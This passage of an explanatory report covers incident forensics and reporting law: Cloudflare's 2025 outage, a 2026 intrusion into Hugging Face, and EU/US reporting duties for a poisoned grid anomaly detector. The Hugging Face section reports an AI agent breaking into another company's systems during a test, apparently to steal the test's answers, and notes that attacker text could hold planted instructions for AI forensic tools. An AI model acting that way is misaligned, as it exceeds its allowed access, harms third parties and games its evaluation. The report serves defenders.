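Outside measurements agree with this account. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, received error responses that lacked the components Cloudflare normally adds for bot checks. The proxy adds them only after successfully processing the Bot Management settings. These measurements confirm where the failure occurred, but they could not show that a database change caused it.

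Finding the cause took much longer than repairing it. Staff took 129 minutes after the first errors to focus on the feature file, another 47 to test the old one and 6 to install it worldwide. A single timeline of error rates, recent changes and feature-file updates might have shortened the search considerably, because the failures could change only when a new file arrived, and a pulse-wave attack would not be expected to follow that schedule.

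Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, describes a broader weakness. The company tested new software on a small share of traffic first, but sent configuration changes, including the feature file, to its whole network within seconds. The proxy should have used safe default settings when it could not read the file and let traffic through when the bot module failed.

Cloudflare's own access controls also slowed the responders by keeping some of them from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was down.

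A second outage on 5 December 2025 affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. It also followed a configuration change that spread everywhere at once, but in a different security tool, so repairing the feature file alone would not have prevented it.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic checks and a return to the old settings if something went wrong. If the proxy cannot read a new feature file, it keeps the last good one, or fails open if that is missing. Engineers now have backup access to 18 essential services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April. New coding rules require programs to check that their inputs are as expected.

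The company says that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible for the new proxy, where the file caused visible errors. On the old proxy, a check that counted only errors would have missed the fault. Operators therefore also need to monitor the scores during a gradual release. If 2% of requests normally score zero and that share rises to 100% on the first machines to receive a file, the release should stop.

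### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to make sense of thousands of hostile actions, whereas Cloudflare had to find a single fault. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models both to detect the intrusion and to analyse it.

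A model that sorts security alerts helped to flag the compromise by connecting several signals that were easy to overlook individually. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agent's early probes fell below the company's threshold for escalation.

The investigators recovered some of the agent's logs from a machine outside Hugging Face's network. They matched these with the company's platform logs to compare what the agent had tried to do with what had happened on the servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting technical report, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. The actions took place between 9 and 13 July, on average one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July.

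A person reading the log at one minute per action would need 293 hours. Hugging Face instead had language-model agents rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and try to separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than the days such work would usually take.

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the material to leading models hosted by other companies. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the intruder's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

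OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. An organisation that waits until an incident to apply may lose time. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing a model that can run locally before an incident occurs. The test should include an old incident whose timeline is known, because a model that accepts the material may still misread it.

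The disclosure gives no error rate for the reconstruction. The agents were also reading text written by an attacker, which could have contained planted instructions or false explanations. CoSAI warns that AI forensic tools can become targets and suggests running them in isolation. Investigators can check a sample of the model's conclusions against the original records, and should check every conclusion that would lead them to declare a system clean.

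Some evidence was misleading without any intent to deceive. SANS reports that the intruding agent left behind its own commentary and pieces of test code that investigators could not distinguish from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The SANS article, whose author also co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, recommends rebuilding over trying to reconstruct an attack path that may be partly imaginary. Rebuilding is often the safer way to restore a system, but it doesn't show what the intruder read or copied, so it cannot replace the analysis.

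The assessment of the damage changed during the investigation. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data. According to the later report, the intruder accessed five customer datasets and read some records of search queries. That report covers only the 17,600 actions that investigators could recover. The first disclosure mentions tens of thousands of automated actions, and it is unclear how many of them are missing from the later report.

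Hugging Face could establish much of what the agent did, but not which model was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

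The case fits the division in FALC between questions that investigators can and cannot yet answer. Ordinary logs were enough to reconstruct thousands of actions. To explain them, Hugging Face and OpenAI both inferred that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test. The inference is strong because OpenAI knew what task it had set, but neither company has shown which input led the agent to break in instead of solving the task.

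## Reporting an incident: duties, channels and gaps

In this invented example, an engineer at an EU electricity distributor notices a remote login by a colleague who is on holiday. It is Tuesday 1 December 2026. By 09:00, staff have confirmed that an intruder entered the network on 20 October, copied plans of the grid and reached a machine that can operate some of the grid's switches, though nobody lost power. On Thursday afternoon, staff run stored traffic through an older version of the anomaly detector and find that someone had poisoned the current one, which is why it missed the intrusion for six weeks.

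The company now has to work out whom to tell. Several laws could apply to it, to its supplier or to a similar company elsewhere, and under most of them harm or disruption triggers the duty to report. A poisoned detector causes neither by itself, because it only removes a warning. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports | In force? |
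|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Operators in listed sectors, such as electricity | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of digital products | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report 14 days after a fix (exploited flaw) or a month later (severe incident) | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 |
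| DORA (EU) | Banks and other financial companies | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovery | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report a month later | Since 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | A full report if the first was incomplete | Yes, but the high-risk class does not apply yet |
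| CIRCIA (US) | Larger companies in 16 sectors, and some smaller ones | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when new facts emerge | No, the final rule is unpublished |

### The operator, its supplier and a bank

The distributor's main reporting duty comes from NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A company must report any significant incident, meaning one that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to others.

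An intruder who can operate switches could have cut off customers, so the distributor has to report even though the power stayed on. The deadlines run from when the distributor becomes aware of the significant incident, not from when the intruder got in. The early warning is due by 09:00 on Wednesday, the fuller notification by 09:00 on Friday, and the final report a month after the distributor submits that notification. Staff discover the poisoning too late to include it in the early warning and less than a day before the notification is due.

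The distributor might never need to report that its detector was poisoned. The final report must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. If the intruder used a stolen password, the password is the root cause. The poisoning explains why the intrusion lasted six weeks but not why it began, so the distributor could leave it out and still file a truthful report. If ten customers of the same supplier did this, the authority would learn of ten stolen passwords and have no reason to examine the detector.

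It is less clear whether a poisoned detector on its own counts as an incident that must be reported. Suppose staff had found the shifted baseline in early October, before anyone took advantage of it. The attacker may have only sent traffic that the detector learned from, without altering any stored record. Arguably, this still compromised the integrity of the company's data, since the baseline no longer described normal activity. But the event must also be capable of causing severe disruption, and a weakened detector makes disruption easier to hide rather than causing it. Companies may voluntarily report what NIS2 calls a near miss, an event that could have compromised data or services but did not.

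NIS2 is a directive, so it binds companies through national laws, and several countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. Reporting forms and portals differ by country. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for reports under several EU laws, but a company shouldn't assume that one filing is enough unless its authorities confirm it. If an intruder also read customers' records, data-protection law sets a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting that.

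The detector's supplier may have a separate duty under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it has reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, as well as any severe incident that affects the product's security. Neither duty depends on an outage. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a detector that outsiders can retrain by sending it traffic. The supplier could argue that the detector learned as designed, from data that the customer chose. The duty is much clearer if an attacker poisoned the supplier's own data and the supplier shipped the damaged model to all its customers.

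If the distributor built the detector for its own use, it has not placed a product on the market, so it has no duty under the CRA. Purely cloud-based services also mostly fall outside the CRA, so a company that sells DDoS filtering from the cloud has to check its duties under NIS2 instead.

For a bank, the rules of DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, replace those of NIS2. An incident that affects critical services is major if it involves malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to a loss of data, even if every service stays up. A bank in the distributor's position would therefore have to report the intrusion, and could have as little as four hours to do so after classifying it as major. If the bank had found only a poisoned baseline and no intruder, the event would be major only if it met other thresholds, such as the number of clients affected, the duration or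 the cost, and it would probably meet none of them. The bank could still report the poisoning voluntarily as a significant cyber threat.

### Does the AI Act cover security detectors?

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to national authorities. In electricity supply, the high-risk class covers AI systems intended as safety components. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A system intended only to detect intrusions therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk class and Article 73.

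A recital guides interpretation but isn't binding, and the binding rules leave some room to argue about whether a cybersecurity component is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, redefined that term. The definition includes any component whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and any component whose failure endangers them. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, and neither does a new paragraph listing uses that don't count, such as performance optimisation and convenience.

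A detector guarding the controls of a power station probably isn't a safety component, on the stronger reading, because the intruder creates the danger and the detector only fails to report it. Someone could still argue that it is one, because an intruder it misses could injure people. Courts haven't had to decide this, because the high-risk rules don't yet apply.

The European Commission has so far sided with the recital. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, lists their examples for electricity. AI that detects anomalies in operating data to monitor critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, is high-risk. AI that monitors a grid's networks for cybersecurity is not, even though it could run the same algorithm on the same computer.

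They differ in the purpose the provider gives the system. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding human oversight doesn't change that purpose, so a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve its decisions. The Commission also treats several AI systems as one if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. If the distributor's detector fed its scores into software that decides when to shut down part of the grid, the combined system could be high-risk, and the exclusion for purely cybersecurity components would no longer apply.

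A further condition, according to McCann FitzGerald, is that the company using the system must be a designated "critical entity" under another EU directive. A supplier might therefore sell identical detectors to two grid companies and have duties for only one of them. Companies don't have to tell suppliers that they are designated and can instead demand compliance with the high-risk rules in their purchasing documents.

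The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, expects the final version by the end of the year. Because the draft appeared before the amending regulation, the final version could still change how the Commission applies the new definition.

Article 73 is even less relevant for now because of the Act's timetable. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, the general start date remains 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 73 follows the general date, but it cannot apply to grid detectors before 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

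Systems in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Weekly retraining probably wouldn't count as a design change, but a new type of model might. A grid detector installed in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

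Even if the detector had been classed as high-risk, the invented case would not have triggered a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that determine when such duties apply. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. The intruder copied plans and turned nothing off, so none of these applies unless the theft itself breached fundamental-rights law. Unlike Article 73, NIS2 covers incidents that could have caused harm even if they did not.

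Newer American state laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53 counts some events that raise risk without causing harm as reportable incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and New York has adopted the same definition. But both laws are aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models, so an electricity company whose small anomaly detector goes wrong has nothing to report under either.

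### The pending US rule, and one that already applies

If the distributor were American, it would in future have to report incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. The law needs a detailed rule before it takes effect, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has repeatedly missed its targets for finishing one. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The final rule's contents are unknown, so any analysis has to rely on the Act and the rule CISA proposed in 2024.

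The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to a CISA estimate cited in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred.

National Law Review describes two tests for such an incident. The event must "actually" jeopardise an information system or the data on it; the possibility of harm is not enough. It must also be substantial, for example through a serious loss of confidentiality or integrity, a serious effect on safety, a major disruption of operations or a significant compromise of a third party.

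Six weeks of unauthorised access to grid plans and switches would probably meet both tests, even without an outage. It is doubtful whether a poisoned detector with no intruder would, because the loss of integrity affects one security tool and the company would have to judge whether that is substantial. A poisoned model delivered by a compromised supplier is more likely to qualify, since the third-party criterion could apply.

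The proposal would also let CISA subpoena information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), it would require organisations to keep records related to a reported incident for two years. This requirement would help investigators of slow poisoning only if the operator had already been saving old baselines and training data.

Even before CIRCIA's reporting rules take effect, many US grid companies must report certain cyber incidents within one hour of determining that they are reportable. This duty comes from CIP-008, a standard issued by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. CIP-008 covers compromises of the systems that control or monitor electronic access to important grid equipment, and an intrusion detector can be such a system. If it is, the company must report a compromise of the detector even if nothing else is affected, and must report an attempted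 compromise by the end of the next day.

This rule is closer to the invented case than any other discussed here, but it does not specify whether sending misleading traffic to a detector "compromises" it. The standard also focuses on generation and high-voltage transmission, so it may not cover a local distributor.

### Voluntary channels

Companies can report incidents even where no law requires it. CISA's updated reporting form, released on 9 November 2026, is open to any organisation. It uses ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the research organisation MITRE, so that CISA can link similar incidents. MeriTalk mentions questions on malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. Poisoned training data fits none of these categories well, so a company reporting it should describe it in its own words.

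CISA also has a channel specifically for AI. In January 2025 its partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook grew out of two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to attacks on AI systems. It contains one checklist for routine information sharing and another for reporting a particular incident or vulnerability. The incident checklist includes how the company discovered the problem, which AI systems it affected and what the attackers did. Because the checklist has to work for every kind of AI system, a company reporting on a detector must itself add the alarm threshold, the history of the baseline and the false-positive rate.

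The playbook covers cybersecurity but not AI safety. If a poisoned detector helped an intruder black out a hospital, the poisoning would belong in a report under the playbook, but the harm to patients would not. Article 73 covers that kind of harm, but the detector would probably be exempt because its purpose is cybersecurity. Neither channel is therefore designed to collect a full account of the incident, from the poisoned data to the injured patients.

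Companies that share through the playbook can mark how widely recipients may pass the information on. For legal protection, they rely largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits their liability and exempts what they share from public-records requests. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, the act expired on 1 October 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026. A company should therefore have its lawyers confirm that the act is in force on the day it shares anything.

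MITRE runs a separate scheme alongside its ATLAS catalogue, in which organisations submit incidents and MITRE shares anonymised versions with trusted members. The scheme suits poisoning and evasion because ATLAS has standard descriptions for both. Anonymity encourages companies to take part, but if it hides which product failed, other customers can't tell whether they use the same one.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor collects cases from news media. Both work best for failures that outsiders notice, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a car crash. News media seldom report that a detector has silently accepted hostile traffic.

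Apruzzese and colleagues' search of the AI Incident Database, which found no incident caused by the gradient-based attacks common in research, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Cases are also hard to count because the database hosts several classification schemes and, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, none has been applied to every entry.

### Near misses and the problem of counting

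Sidhu and colleagues find that the OECD and the AI Act require actual harm in their definitions of an AI incident, while the AI Incident Database and some other schemes also include events that could have caused harm. A poisoned baseline that staff find before an attacker exploits it is a near miss, so any count based on actual harm excludes it.

The argument for collecting near misses is that the next operator may be less lucky. Other high-risk industries monitor them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Near misses may be especially informative about detectors because an intruder who succeeds may delete the evidence, whereas a company that catches the poisoning early can still compare the old and new baselines.

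The main argument against reporting near misses is volume. If each of the 316,000 organisations that CIRCIA might cover reported one near miss a month, CISA would receive about 10,400 reports a day. That is nearly as many reports as the SOC in the earlier example had alarms, and CISA would have the same trouble finding the important ones. Companies have already made this complaint about actual incidents. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes objections that the proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports.

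A narrow definition of a reportable incident would prevent most of the excess reports. It could cover only cases in which a company has evidence that someone deliberately changed what a deployed detector had learned, whether or not an attack followed. It would exclude failed probes, ordinary drift and false alarms. Each report would then be worth reading, and there should be few of them because the evidence is hard to obtain.

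Incidents are hard to count even when everyone agrees on a definition. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count once or many times. The distributor's detector may have wrongly passed thousands of flows over six weeks, but most people would call that one incident. If a supplier shipped the same poisoned model to 40 grid companies, a regulator interested in harm might count 40 incidents, while a regulator interested in causes would count one. A report should identify the shared model so that regulators can count either way later.

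### What a useful report contains

Companies reporting an incident seldom know all the facts by the first deadline. Sidhu and colleagues recommend separate initial, follow-up and final reports, linked by a common identifier, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. The first report should require only the information a company can reasonably provide at that stage. These measures prevent early guesses from later being treated as official facts.

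The table applies this advice to the distributor. The details are invented, like the rest of the case, and the scores come from the poisoned baseline in the first worked example.

| What to report | The distributor's answer | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and version | Supplier's product and version number (known) | Other customers can check theirs |
| Role of the detector | Alerted staff but could not block traffic (known) | Shows what followed from a wrong score |
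| Start of the poisoning | About 24 August (estimated) | Tells others how far back to look |
| Start of the intrusion | 20 October (known) | Separates preparation from use |
| How staff found it | An engineer noticed a login (known) | Shows that no automatic check worked |
| Effect on scores | 4.5 on the older baseline, 2.4 on the current one, with a threshold of 3 (known) | Distinguishes poisoning from a disguised attack |
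| Attacker's share of the training data | About a third (estimated) | Shows how much effort the attack took |
| Attacker's access | Sent traffic, and may also have edited training files (unknown) | Determines which protection would have helped |
| Evidence against drift | The baseline returned to normal without 30 suspect sources (known) | Lets others judge the diagnosis |
| Harm | Plans copied, no loss of power (known) | Determines which duties apply |

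Most of these answers depend on the records discussed in the previous section. The fields in CoSAI's framework are a good start for components that use language models.

Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template distinguishes an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. The distributor's incident could "end" when staff removed the intruder, when they restored the old baseline, or when they finished rechecking six weeks of traffic. These events may be weeks apart, so it's better to give the date of each than to choose one as the end.

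How a form treats causes matters even more. The Commission asks what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD's framework distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, so the distributor would list the stolen password as the direct cause and the poisoned detector as a contributing factor, and the poisoning would no longer be missing from the report. Authorities that receive NIS2 reports could get the same benefit by also asking whether a security system failed to detect the incident and why.

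Forms can also miss the people affected. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template focuses narrowly on users when assessing impact. An intrusion detector is used by a few analysts, but it protects everyone who depends on the network. If poisoning led to a blackout, a report might count only five affected users and leave out everyone who lost power.

A report should also record how the problem was discovered, because automatic monitoring misses a lot. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. If many reports showed that an employee had noticed the problem, as the distributor's would, that would be a reason to spend more on independent checks and less on a second detector trained on the same data.

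### How much to disclose

A report to an authority is confidential, at least at first. Whether other companies and the public should learn the details is disputed.

Supporters of disclosure argue that defenders can't look for an attack they have never heard of. MeriTalk quotes Chris Butera of CISA as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". The argument is particularly strong for anomaly detectors because each customer's detector has learned its own baseline. Each customer therefore has to examine its own data, and can do so only if it knows what the poisoning looked like. With an ordinary software flaw, the supplier can send every customer the same patch, which they can install without understanding the flaw. Disclosure also lets outsiders check an explanation, as they did with Cloudflare's detailed account of its November 2025 outage.

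The same facts can also support a case for secrecy. If there is no universal patch, a published method stays useful to attackers for as long as customers need to check their baselines, which may be months. An account that states how much traffic the poisoning required, how long it lasted and which features it shifted would spare the next attacker much of the trial and error. Companies also have their own reasons for secrecy. Mondaq reports complaints that the proposed CIRCIA rule would collect sensitive information from victims, and a database of such reports would be an attractive target. Removing names may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that people can recover sensitive details from anonymised data.

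The evasion tests described earlier give some idea of how much secrecy helps. Hiding the detector's features helped a great deal against Han and colleagues' disguised port scan but much less against their botnet scanning, and in NetMasquerade's case probing could make up for the missing information about features. Secrecy delays attackers who can probe, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the operator notices the probing. Nobody has run a comparable test of how much published incident reports help attackers.

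Much of the dispute over what to share goes away when each detail is considered separately. Other defenders need to know that the attack was poisoning, roughly how long it took, how staff recognised it and which check would have caught it earlier. They rarely need the alarm threshold, the exact features or the list of sources that the detector trusted for training. An attacker has the opposite needs. The hard cases are details that help both sides, such as the product's name and the share of training data that the attacker supplied.

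For those, when to disclose matters more than whether to. The CRA allows the national team that first receives a manufacturer's report to delay passing it on, in exceptional cases, for security reasons. The distributor could do something similar by giving the full record to its supplier and the authorities in the first week. The supplier would then warn other customers privately and tell them how to test their baselines. After an agreed period, say 90 days, the distributor would publish an account that names the product but leaves out the threshold and the trusted sources. It should set the publication date at the start, because it will have little reason to publish once the pressure of the incident has passed.
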